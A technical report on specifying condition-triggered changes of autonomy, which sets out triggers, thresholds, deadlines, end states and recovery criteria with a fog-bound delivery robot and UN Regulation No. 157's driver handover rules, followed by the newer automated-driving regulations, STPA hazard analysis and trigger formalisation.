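# Condition-Triggered Changes of Autonomy: Triggers, Thresholds, Recovery Criteria and Validation

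## What a condition-triggered transition is and what its specification contains

A condition-triggered transition changes how much a system may do without a human. It begins because a stated condition holds, not because a person chose it or it was scheduled. For example, a car loses one of its radars and issues a request for the driver to take over. A spacecraft's bus voltage crosses a limit, and the flight software switches to safe mode, a basic configuration that points the solar panels at the sun and the antenna at the ground. A ship steers itself down a wide seaway until the channel narrows, and then the crew takes the helm. Engineers in driving, aviation, spaceflight, medicine and software have built such mechanisms, often under different names. They all had to decide what starts the change, how quickly it must finish, who is told and when the system may go back.

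### Autonomy, capability and what starts a change

Autonomy here means what a system may do without human approval, and capability means what it is able to do. *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, a NASA paper by Bajwa on how spacecraft handle faults, describes adjustable autonomy as a mix of capability and authority to sense, decide and act. A condition-triggered transition is a rule that changes the system's authority when a specified condition is met. For example, fog can cut a delivery robot's capability within minutes, but without such a rule the robot still has permission to cross roads that its cameras no longer cover.

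A person can also lower a system's autonomy by judging the situation on the spot and pressing a button. A timetable can lower it using only a clock, for example by ending a night-time permission at six in the morning. For a condition-triggered transition, somebody writes down the judgement in advance and a machine applies it to measurements, which may be wrong. This can lead to two errors. In a *missed transition*, the hazardous condition is present but the transition does not start in time. In a *false transition*, the transition starts although the hazardous condition is absent.

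ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) similarly distinguishes external control through operations that the system provides, automated transitions that the system makes when defined conditions hold, and transitions that an external event forces. Its definition of a *system state transition* is broader than this report needs. It covers any process in which a system changes from one state to another, or to the same state, once a condition is satisfied, and an operator's intervention counts as such a condition. One of its examples is a training run that finishes and saves the model to disk, which has nothing to do with autonomy.

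TS 8200 separately defines *control transfer* as a change of the controller, meaning the authorized human or other external agent that performs control over the system. A transfer hands over control points, the parts of the interface where someone can apply control, and can happen without anyone applying control. It consists of disengagement, in which a controller releases a set of control points, and engagement, in which a controller takes them over, sometimes with a confirmation.

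A system can change state without transferring control, as when a robot parks itself in fog. Control can also pass to a new controller with little change in motion, as when a driver takes the wheel at motorway speed. A design is dangerous if it counts the change as finished when the software has released the steering but no one has taken it.

### Terms from automated driving

The most widely used vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. SAE's catalogue page dates the latest revision to April 2021. ISO issues a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and has marked it for revision. At least one reseller lists an *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)*, so a newer edition may be close.

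Of J3016's six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), only the step from 3 to 4 matters much for transitions. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its design limits but depends on a person who stands ready to take over, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. At Level 4 the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone's help. The level belongs to the feature in use at the moment, whatever else the vehicle could do, which is the distinction between autonomy and capability again. (J3016 itself lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, and AI agents have autonomy scales of their own.)

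Three of its terms carry over to other fields.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate, such as road type, speed and weather. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, points out that the manufacturer defines the ODD, which forms part of the product's design. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses "operational domain model" for much the same idea across ships, drones, farm robots and cars.

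*Fallback* is what the system or a person does when the system can no longer continue as before. Under J3016, it is needed after a failure that affects the driving task or an exit from the ODD. A system that can drive can't necessarily perform the fallback. A Level 3 system, for example, may be able to perform it by pulling over where there is a free shoulder, but be unable to perform it where there is none.

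J3016 defines the *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, and the definition's own notes support this, since both a stop in the current lane and a drive back to the depot can qualify. So a specification that uses only the term "minimal risk condition" leaves open whether the car ends up in live traffic. Some machines also cannot make themselves safe by stopping. Hawkins and colleagues mention a drone that the wind has carried out to sea and a submersible that has sunk too deep and should rise. In general, the term therefore means the stable state a system must reach when nobody takes over. UN Regulation No. 185 uses the term "mitigated risk condition".

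### The specification as one row of a table

A specification for one transition fits in a single row with ten fields. The fields combine elements that J3016, TS 8200 and the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues treat separately, though no standard cited here prescribes exactly these ten. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that hand control back to the driver, is a legal example of such a specification.

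The table below lists the row's fields vertically and fills them in for an invented delivery robot that travels on pavements at 1.5 m/s. All its numbers are illustrative. The visibility limit is based on road crossings. The robot takes 4 seconds to cross a 6 m road, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 56 m in that time. The manufacturer therefore limits the ODD to visibility of 60 m or more, and sets the threshold 15 m higher to allow for errors in the visibility estimate.

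| Field | What it fixes | Delivery robot in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | The level of autonomy from which the transition applies | Unsupervised delivery: the robot uses pavements and crosses roads without approval |
| Trigger | The condition that starts the transition, in terms a machine can decide | Estimated visibility is too low, or there is no valid estimate |
| Threshold and duration | The value, count or duration at which the measured quantity makes the trigger true | Below 75 m, or no estimate, in three consecutive readings one second apart |
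| Monitor | The component that measures the quantity and decides whether the trigger holds | A visibility estimator on its own processor, separate from the route planner |
| Deadline | The longest permitted transition phase, from trigger to completed change | 20 seconds |
| Permitted actions | What the system may do during the transition phase | Finish a crossing already under way, start no new one, otherwise move at 0.5 m/s at most to a standing place |
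| Notification | Who learns what, by when, and what follows if nobody answers | The remote operator gets position, reading and camera image within 2 seconds; after 60 seconds without a reply the alert goes to a supervisor |
| End state | The stable state to reach, and a substitute if the system cannot reach it | Stationary on the building side of the pavement, lights on, no motion without the operator's command; failing that, stationary at the nearest point off the road |
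| Recovery criterion | What must be true before the earlier autonomy may return | Visibility above 100 m for five minutes, a successful sensor self-test, and release by the operator |
| Validation evidence | The tests and analyses that support the other nine entries | Runs in natural and artificial fog against an independent visibility meter, with counts of missed and false transitions; tests with a covered sensor and a cut radio link |

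Each field left blank causes a different problem. If the starting mode is missing, the rule applies in every mode. If fog arrives while a remote operator is steering the robot across a road, for example, the rule cuts off the only person who could get it to the other side.

A trigger such as "bad weather" is useless because no machine can determine whether it has been met. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot whose domain includes rain but excludes snow. When heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear boundary to detect.

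If the specification omits the threshold, each programmer picks one. A threshold without a duration can let a single noisy reading stop the robot. Bajwa recounts that NASA's Kepler space telescope went into safe mode several times on false positives from sensor noise. Spacecraft engineers filter out such readings with a "persistence" setting, the time a value must stay past its limit before the system responds. Requiring three readings one second apart delays the robot's response by at least two seconds, in which it travels 3 m at full speed. Limits on separate quantities also need checking against one another. As an example of a boundary with several parameters, Hawkins and colleagues describe a vehicle that may drive in fog by day with at least 10 m of visibility and below 60 mph. They mean to show how parameters interact, but taken literally the rule permits a car to travel at nearly 27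 m/s with less than 0.4 seconds of clear road ahead.

If the specification doesn't name a monitor, the software that the fog is degrading usually ends up doing the monitoring. A perception system that misses pedestrians in thick fog produces the same output as it would on an empty pavement. An ISO/IEC document models a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it, and treats the second as an external agent. It also classes uncertain states as unsafe, which is a good reason for the robot's trigger to include the absence of a valid estimate.

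If the specification sets no deadline, a transition can't fail for being too slow, so a robot that takes three minutes to leave the road still complies. The deadline matters most when a *backup controller*, which is simpler and has established safety properties, takes over from a more capable but less verified controller. The switch has to happen while the system is still in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup controller can keep it safe.

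If a specification leaves the permitted actions blank, engineers may be tempted to fill in "stop", and a robot that stops immediately may do so in the middle of a road. J3016 expressly allows a driving system to operate outside its ODD for a short time while it performs the fallback, and allows designers to restrict its speed and steering during that time.

The notification field has to specify both the message to the operator and what the robot does if no reply arrives. If the field is empty, the operator may learn about the stranded robot from a customer. If it specifies only the message, a broken radio link leaves the robot with no next step, in what TS 8200 calls an out of control state, in which the system cannot receive or carry out instructions.

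A gap in the specified end state can undo the whole transition. According to TS 8200, a system whose transition fails can revert to its original state and then retry or stay there. That is sensible after a failed software update, but the robot would go back to driving through fog, so the row lists a second place to stop.

If the recovery field is empty, the robot may restart at the first clear reading and stop again at the next bad one, or it may never restart, leaving staff to improvise a reset. The table entry prevents repeated stopping and starting with *hysteresis*, a gap between the threshold for leaving a mode (75 m) and the threshold for returning to it (100 m). It prevents improvised resets with a *latch*, a rule that keeps the system in the reduced mode until a defined reset (here, the operator's release), even if the trigger has cleared.

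Without validation evidence, the other nine entries describe only what the system is intended to do. Hawkins and colleagues call for evidence on four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. They also expect simulation and analysis where the boundary is complex, because tests can only sample it.

### Why reductions are automatic and increases need authorization

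Most systems of this kind are allowed to lower their own autonomy but need outside help to raise it again. Bajwa describes a common spacecraft strategy in which an automated command enters safe mode and later remedies come from the ground: a direct command to leave safe mode, then a new command sequence, then new flight software. In J3016's example of a campus fleet, the dispatching organization engages each vehicle's driving system only after verifying that the vehicle is ready.

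This is partly because the two possible errors are not equally harmful. Suppose that driving unsupervised in fog is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop. The robot should then stop whenever the probability *p* of fog satisfies 1,000*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, whenever *p* exceeds about 0.1%. By the same calculation, it should stay parked until the probability of clear air exceeds about 99.9%.

The sum does not show why a human should be involved, since a good enough sensor could in principle supply the 99.9%. One reason is time, because a reduction often has to happen faster than a person can respond, whereas a parked robot loses only minutes while it waits for one. The other is independence. The monitor used to check that the air is clear is the same one whose failure may have caused the stop, and a reading that returns to normal does not show whether the fog lifted or the sensor stuck.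 An operator with a camera image and a weather report has evidence that does not depend on that monitor. In the terms of TS 8200, the trigger is a sufficient condition, which causes the transition by itself, while clear air is only a necessary condition for the return.

Hawkins and colleagues find a similar asymmetry by listing transitions. They define four states by whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain, then assess the transitions between them. Two transitions "should never happen", and in both the system starts operating autonomously outside its domain. They rate the transitions that end autonomous operation as safe or conditionally safe. If the system is still inside its domain or just leaving it, the condition is that someone can take control in time.

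That condition limits how freely a designer can let a system give up control. A false transition on a self-steering ship in a wide channel hands the helm to a crew who may not be able to take it. Hawkins and colleagues also report that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilize a car's steering after a takeover. The robot can use a very sensitive trigger because its end state needs no human, but this doesn't work for a system whose only fallback is an unprepared human. For that reason, J3016 allows a Level 4 vehicle to refuse its passenger the controls during a fallback.

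The return does not always need a person either. Hawkins and colleagues classify resuming autonomous operation inside the domain as a normal transition. Automatic return is easier to defend where the system can measure the condition directly, changes are frequent (the same ship may pass through a dozen narrows in a day) and a wrong return does little harm before the monitor detects it. Even then, whoever approved the recovery criterion authorized the increase in autonomy in advance.

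## A complete specification in law: handing a car back to its driver

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) puts nearly a whole row of this kind into law. It sets the conditions for approving vehicles with an automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane. The system is for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic, and it is Level 3 in SAE's scheme. The original version of the regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, permits up to 130 km/h, but only vehicles that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop may exceed 60 km/h.

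The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021. It has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The figures below come from the consolidated text of March 2023, which the UN publishes for documentation; the legally binding text is ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2022/59/Rev.1. The register lists seven later notifications of amendments, the last two from 19 January 2026, so an engineer should check each figure against the amendments before designing to it.

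### What the regulation fixes and what it leaves open

| Field | Fixed by the regulation | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | System active on a permitted road, at 130 km/h or less | The top speed within that limit |
| Trigger | Planned events, unplanned events, failures, and an absent, unbuckled or unavailable driver | The full list of events, and what weather counts |
| Threshold and duration | Over 1 s out of the seat; fewer than two signs of availability in 30 s, then at most 15 s of warning | Which signs to use; the force and duration of a steering override |
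| Monitor | A continuous self-check and a system that recognises whether the driver is available | Sensors and software |
| Deadline | At least 10 s for the driver; standstill before any planned event | The longest wait in all other cases |
| Permitted actions | Keep driving, slow down if safety calls for it, stop only if the situation requires it | How far to slow down |
| Notification | A visual signal plus a sound or vibration; stronger, and with a haptic warning, after 4 s at the latest | The design of the signals and of the escalation |
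| End state | Standstill, hazard lights on, no further movement without manual input | Where to stop, within a duty to minimise risk |
| Recovery criterion | After a minimum risk manoeuvre, a new engine start; always a deliberate action by the driver | The environmental conditions that allow activation |
| Validation evidence | An audit, track tests and public-road tests | The analysis behind every declared value |

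A tester can check many of the entries in the middle column with a stopwatch, but the entries in the right-hand column need judgement. For example, a driver can override the steering by turning the wheel once the input exceeds "a reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override". The threshold must include a force and a duration, and must vary with signs of the driver's attention, but the regulation gives no number for the force or the duration. The manufacturer chooses the numbers and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests the vehicle for the approval authority. The regulation also uses "reasonable threshold" for how firmly a driver must press the brake or accelerator, or move the indicator, to start a handover.

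Similarly, "inclement weather" appears among the examples of unplanned events, but with no figure for rain or visibility. The manufacturer has to define it in measurable terms, declare which situations lead to a handover, and describe how the system compensates when conditions shorten its detection range.

### Triggers on the road and in the driver's seat

*Transition demand* is the regulation's term for the request that the driver take over. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. The driver must have at least ten seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in that time and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so the demand has to come at least 524 m before the exit. At 60 km/h, the minimum is about 200 m.

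Roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry come without such notice, so the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects them. The driver may then respond too late. The regulation's table of detection ranges requires a range of 150 m at 130 km/h, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. The system itself must therefore stop for a blocked lane, using emergency braking if necessary.

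A failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation also triggers an immediate demand. The loss of a single sensor normally counts as an ordinary failure. *Severe* failures, such as the loss of an electronic control unit, the power supply or the brakes, are rarer and directly affect safe operation. They change the timetable described below.

The remaining triggers concern the driver. The system must issue a demand when the driver has been out of the seat for more than a second or has unbuckled the belt. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or the use of a control that only the driver operates, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. When it judges the driver unavailable, it must give a distinctive warning at once, and it must issue the demand if the driver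 has not taken appropriate action after 15 seconds of warning.

Under this rule, the monitor must detect evidence that the driver is awake. If low sun blinds the camera and fewer than two signs remain measurable, the warning starts just as it would for a sleeping driver. The rule therefore causes some false transitions, because a driver who sits very still in dark glasses may get a demand to take over while wide awake.

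### From the last sign of life to a standstill

Suppose the driver falls asleep while the car is travelling at 130 km/h, immediately after the monitor has registered two signs of availability. If the manufacturer has set the longest delay the regulation allows before the demand and the shortest wait it allows afterwards, the sequence is as follows.

| Event | Time since the last signs | Distance travelled |
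|---|---|---|
| System treats the driver as unavailable and warns | 30 s | 1,083 m |
| Transition demand | 45 s | 1,625 m |
| Escalated demand with haptic warning | 49 s | 1,769 m |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 55 s | 1,986 m |
| Standstill after braking at 4 m/s² | 64 s | 2,149 m |

The car thus travels more than 2 km with nobody available to take over. The design allows for this because the system keeps driving throughout, but it means that a Level 3 car must still drive competently after issuing a demand.

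The 30, 15 and 4 seconds are maximums, but the ten seconds between the demand and the manoeuvre are a minimum, which protects the driver from a car that starts braking too soon. The regulation sets no maximum for this interval. Unless a planned event lay ahead, a car could wait 30 seconds without breaking a numerical limit, though its manufacturer would still have to persuade the technical service that the wait created no unreasonable risk.

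After a severe failure, the system may, but does not have to, begin the manoeuvre at once. The manufacturer declares which failures lead to an immediate stop. Even then, the system must aim to give the driver a safe way of taking control.

During the transition phase the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it, or a braking jolt meant to rouse the driver begins below 20 km/h. A system that can change lanes should not start a lane change during which it is already due to issue a demand. Films and games on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the demand appears. The rule does not cover phones, so a driver absorbed in one has only the warnings to go by.

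The regulation in effect latches the trigger. The demand to take the wheel continues until the system deactivates or the minimum risk manoeuvre starts, even if the driver buckles up again or the rain stops.

During the manoeuvre, the car aims to decelerate at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods, as a jolt to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. It must head for the stopping place that reduces risk most under the circumstances, which could be an emergency lane, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. A car that can't change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on, so the ability to change lanes is a condition for driving faster than 60 km/h.

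### Completing the handover and going back

The regulation also defines when a driver has taken over. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, and the design must ensure that the driver is steering when the system switches off, for example by placing the switch on the steering wheel. If the driver presses the brake without holding the wheel, the car slows down, but the system keeps steering and issues a demand to take over. During a demand, the driver can take over just by holding the wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The system may not then switch automatically to a lesser assistance function that keeps steering or controlling the speed.

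How the driver can reactivate the system depends on how the handover ended. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system deactivates, and the driver can't reactivate it until the next engine start. Restarting the engine takes a few seconds and doesn't prove that the driver has recovered, but the usual conditions for activation also apply: a belted and available driver, a suitable road and surroundings, no relevant failure, a passed self-check and a working data recorder. The regulation exempts automatic restarts by stop-start systems from the rule that the system is off after every engine start, but the paragraph on reactivation doesn't specify whether such a restart also allows reactivation after a minimum risk manoeuvre.

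After an ordinary handover, such as one at the edge of a fog bank, the driver may switch the system back on as soon as conditions allow. The regulation contains no hysteresis, since it sets no waiting time and no stricter threshold for switching back on. In patchy fog, a driver could face several takeover demands in a few minutes, and only the need to switch the system back on deliberately each time would slow the cycle.

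### What the recorder must store

Every car with such a system needs a recorder for exchanges of control. It must store:

- each activation and deactivation, with the way the driver deactivated the system;
- each transition demand, with one of eight causes (planned event, unplanned event, unavailable driver, absent or unbuckled driver, system failure, braking, accelerating, or use of the indicator);
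- each minimum risk manoeuvre, the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, and each severe failure;
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input, any detected collision, and any trigger of the separate crash recorder;
- aborted lane changes, and other lane-change events if they happen shortly before certain incidents.

Each entry includes the date, the time to the second and a means of identifying the software version. The data must survive a crash of defined severity. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

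An investigator can use this record to count handovers by cause, but an entry for an "unplanned event" doesn't show whether the event was fog or roadworks, or what the sensors measured. That makes false transitions hard to identify. A missed transition leaves no demand in the record, so the investigator has to infer it from an emergency manoeuvre or a collision with no demand before it. The minimum list also omits the start of the 15-second availability warning. Because each timestamp may be off by a second in either direction, a recorded interval of ten seconds could have lasted as little as eight.

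### Regulation No. 185: when to fall back, but not how

A timetable for handing control back to a driver on a motorway is of little use for a driverless taxi. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle standards, adopted a broader framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The framework consists of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26.

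The UN regulation and the GTR have different legal effects. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that the EU, Japan, South Korea and others treat UN regulations as binding once they apply them, and recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is a template that the United States, China and Canada can also use. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that after the vote each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and notifies WP.29 of the reason if it can't. GTR No. 26 therefore has no single date on which it starts to bind manufacturers.

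The June vote did not bring Regulation No. 185 into force either. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still listed it as a draft. It will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice.

The two texts take a different approach to fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, their performance requirements establish when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The document is an entry on a website that catalogues regulatory drafts, and it describes a proposal for the guidance that will accompany both texts. The proposed guidance expects the vehicle to stop fully with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and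 driving to the nearest parking space.

At least one number seems to have carried over from the older regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 proposal that set the fallback deceleration at 4 m/s² in an annex table of the GTR. GRVA, the responsible working party, adopted a revised version that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

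The experts found it harder to settle which end states are acceptable. The texts distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over, from features that don't. In April 2026 SAE objected to a passage in the guidance which implied that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises SAE's replacement text, which would have both kinds aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs also records that another paper, four days later, recommended postponing an explanation of the end-state paragraph to the next phase of work because the group had not fully explored how the two kinds of vehicle would differ. The later proposal with the parking brake and the list of stopping places dropped one paragraph of the earlier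 text in response.

This could matter a great deal on the road, because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. In a second April paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that a manufacturer has to report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not that it reached one in an unsafe location. On that reading, a driverless car that stops in the fast lane has completed its fallback, and the stop alone would not be reportable. The guidance might still narrow the range of acceptable stops. A further draft was due before GRVA in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The drafting group also plans to amend both regulations, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final proposals.

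China's national rule builds on the GTR draft and adds "more detailed provisions", the country's representative told GRVA in January 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rule, GB 44721:2026, is a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user of a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the system must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, and it must be capable of changing lanes to do so. Regulation No. 157 requires that capability only above 60 km/h. A system built solely for traffic jams could therefore meet the older UN rule by stopping in its lane every time, but would need more equipment to meet the Chinese one.

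### Fixed numbers and safety cases

Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough. According to Inside Global Tech, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria.

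The newer rules differ from Regulation No. 157 in degree. Regulation No. 157 already requires a manufacturer to justify its override threshold, its list of unplanned events and its choice of severe failures. The newer rules extend this to most of the specification, so most of the content of the first table above would move to its right-hand column.

The main advantage of a safety case is that it can cover a wider range of systems. A rule that a vehicle must not move after standstill without manual input makes sense with a driver on board, but it could strand an empty taxi on a level crossing. A safety case allows the designer to argue for moving on to a parking space. It can also show that a number is too low for a particular system. If a manufacturer's own trials show that its drivers need 15 seconds to take over, a safety case based on ten seconds has an obvious flaw. Regulation No. 157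 also requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but a company that meets the explicit minimum has less reason to check whether its drivers need longer.

Regulators lose a quick and uniform check. A tester can establish in one run whether a warning escalates within four seconds. An assessor deciding whether a manufacturer's chosen interval is adequate has to understand the evidence about drivers, the traffic and the system's remaining abilities, and two competent assessors may disagree. The decision matters more under mutual recognition, because other countries accept the approval without having examined the manufacturer's argument. At GRVA's January session, Switzerland asked whether a requirement on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive approvals. The United Kingdom's representative answered that it would apply only to those that grant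 them.

Cars also become harder to compare. Anyone can look up the ten-second minimum in Regulation No. 157, but an interval that a company justified in its safety case may appear only in the file it submits to the authority. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the new rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as the beginning of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

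Fixed minimums seem most worth keeping where a human has to respond, because how quickly a person wakes up doesn't depend on the make of car. A safety case could then justify a longer interval but never a shorter one. End states vary too much for a single number, but regulators could define an unsafe stopping place and require a report whenever a vehicle stops in one. Without that definition, a manufacturer could count a stop in live traffic as evidence that its fallback works.

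## Choosing the triggers and writing them precisely

To define "inclement weather" for UN Regulation No. 157, a manufacturer first has to find the conditions under which its system becomes dangerous. It can then turn each condition into a precise trigger.

### From a hazard to a trigger

One method for finding these conditions is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents caused by faulty control as well as by broken parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe its four stages in the *STPA Handbook*. The example of the delivery robot in fog shows how these stages lead to a trigger.

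The analyst begins with the losses to avoid, here a collision on a road crossing, and the hazards that could cause them. One hazard is that the robot is in a traffic lane and can't detect approaching cars in time. A hazard is a state of the whole system. Fog and camera failure are possible causes of that state, not hazards themselves, and an analyst who starts from them may overlook other causes, such as a parked van that blocks the view. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the robot must stay out of traffic lanes unless it can detect approaching cars in time.

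The next stage is a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. In the robot, a mode manager grants or withdraws the route planner's permission to cross roads, and a visibility estimator reports to the mode manager. The analyst then examines each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command "withdraw permission to cross", each one concerns a different field of the specification:

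| How the command is unsafe | Example | Field that should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Permission stays in place while the robot waits at the kerb in thick fog | Trigger |
| Given in the wrong situation | The command arrives halfway across, and the robot stops there | Permitted actions |
| Too early or too late | The command arrives just after the robot has left the kerb | Threshold and duration |
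| Ends too soon or lasts too long | Permission returns during a brief gap in the fog | Recovery criterion |

Leveson and Thomas want each entry to state the actual condition, not what the controller believes. A trigger can only refer to measurements, however, so the last stage is to look for reasons why the measurements might not match the actual condition. The estimator may have measured visibility along a clear pavement while fog lay over the road, so the trigger should use visibility measured towards oncoming traffic. The estimator may also have crashed, leaving the mode manager to use a default value. The robot's specification already covers this case because its trigger includes a missing estimate.

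A working sensor can still give a false indication. In slides introducing STPA, Thomas (2024) describes a lander whose legs vibrated as they deployed. The computer received a touchdown indication in mid-air and disabled the thrusters, and the lander crashed.

In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) use the analysis to build working monitors for a simulated emergency braking system. The same unsafe action, such as braking too late, can originate in the sensor data, the messages between components or the control software, so they place a different type of monitor at each level. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to advanced AI systems and notes that it also works on systems already in use.

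### Triggering conditions and the edge of the domain

A car can behave dangerously while every component works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), addresses this problem. It defines a *triggering condition* as a condition in a scenario that activates a weakness in the system's specification or performance, and so initiates a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A trigger should detect such a condition if possible, but the condition doesn't itself start a transition, despite its name.

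Sometimes a system can't detect the condition that should trigger the change. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and a system that could recognise it would not have braked. The designer has to improve the perception, restrict where the system operates, or find something measurable that accompanies the problem. Fog is easier to use as a trigger because a robot can detect it without detecting the cars it hides. NHTSA used an earlier version of the ISO standard to look for hazards and "triggering events" in a generic Level 3 system's lane centring and lane changes.

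The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues starts with a system that is already outside its domain and lists six ways this can happen. Better triggers help with three of them, when the system fails to recognise the boundary, recognises it too late, or has a badly defined boundary. The other three are a sudden change such as a flash flood, a handover that nobody can accept, and a transition that takes too long. In a flash flood, a trigger can shorten the time the car spends outside its domain but can't stop the car from leaving it.

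Hawkins and colleagues also accept proxy measurements where a system can't measure the boundary directly. In their example, a car uses the threshold for rapid windscreen wiping to detect its maximum permitted rainfall. They consider this acceptable because rapid wiping starts in lighter rain than the limit. However, spray from a lorry might also trigger rapid wiping, and an engineer who later retunes the wipers could unknowingly move the edge of the domain.

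Simplified boundaries need similar care. The same guidance describes a drone that may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses the simpler rule "below 12 km/h". If the drone averages its wind readings, an average wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h satisfies the simpler rule even though the gusts exceed the 20 km/h limit.

### Five kinds of trigger

It helps to sort triggers by what they observe, because each kind has its own blind spots.

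| What the trigger observes | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Visibility below 60 m | Conditions nobody listed, and problems inside the system on a clear day |
| A component fault | A camera stops sending images | Hazards without a fault, and faults whose output looks plausible |
| The system's own performance or uncertainty | Low confidence in detected objects | Mistakes made with high confidence |
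| The human's availability | No sign that the driver is awake | A driver who is awake but does not understand the situation |
| Accumulated counts or budgets | Five emergency stops in one hour | A single severe event, and anything before a counter reset |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible" to the prompts that analysts use to look for possible deviations in a design, to help them find faults that produce plausible output. For example, a camera might freeze on its last image of an empty road. A fault trigger that checks only whether images arrive would miss this, but one that checks whether successive images differ might catch it.

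A system that monitors the human can have its own triggering conditions. ISO describes a car with one weakness in its perception and another in the camera that checks the driver's attention. Harm requires both weaknesses to be triggered while the driver is inattentive. If low sun can trigger both, the two failures are much more likely to coincide than if they were independent.

### From "poor visibility" to a formula

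"Poor visibility" doesn't specify whose visibility, in which direction or for how long. The robot needs to detect a car 60 m away before it crosses, so the quantity to measure, *v*, is the distance at which its sensors can detect an approaching car. This can differ from a weather station's figure. Headlights may increase it at night, and a dirty lens may reduce it on a clear day. Suppose the estimator updates *v* once a second and an invalid estimate counts as 0 m. The condition becomes "*v* has been below 60 m for more than 2 seconds". (60 m is the edge of the robot's domain; its actual threshold of 75 m includes a margin.)

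*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for such conditions on quantities that vary over time. Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that turns STL formulas into running monitors. The robot's condition can be written as

H[0,2] (v < 60)

where H stands for "historically". The formula is true now if *v* was below 60 m at every moment from two seconds ago until now. With one reading a second, the interval contains three readings, as in the robot's specification. Anything that happens between readings goes unseen.

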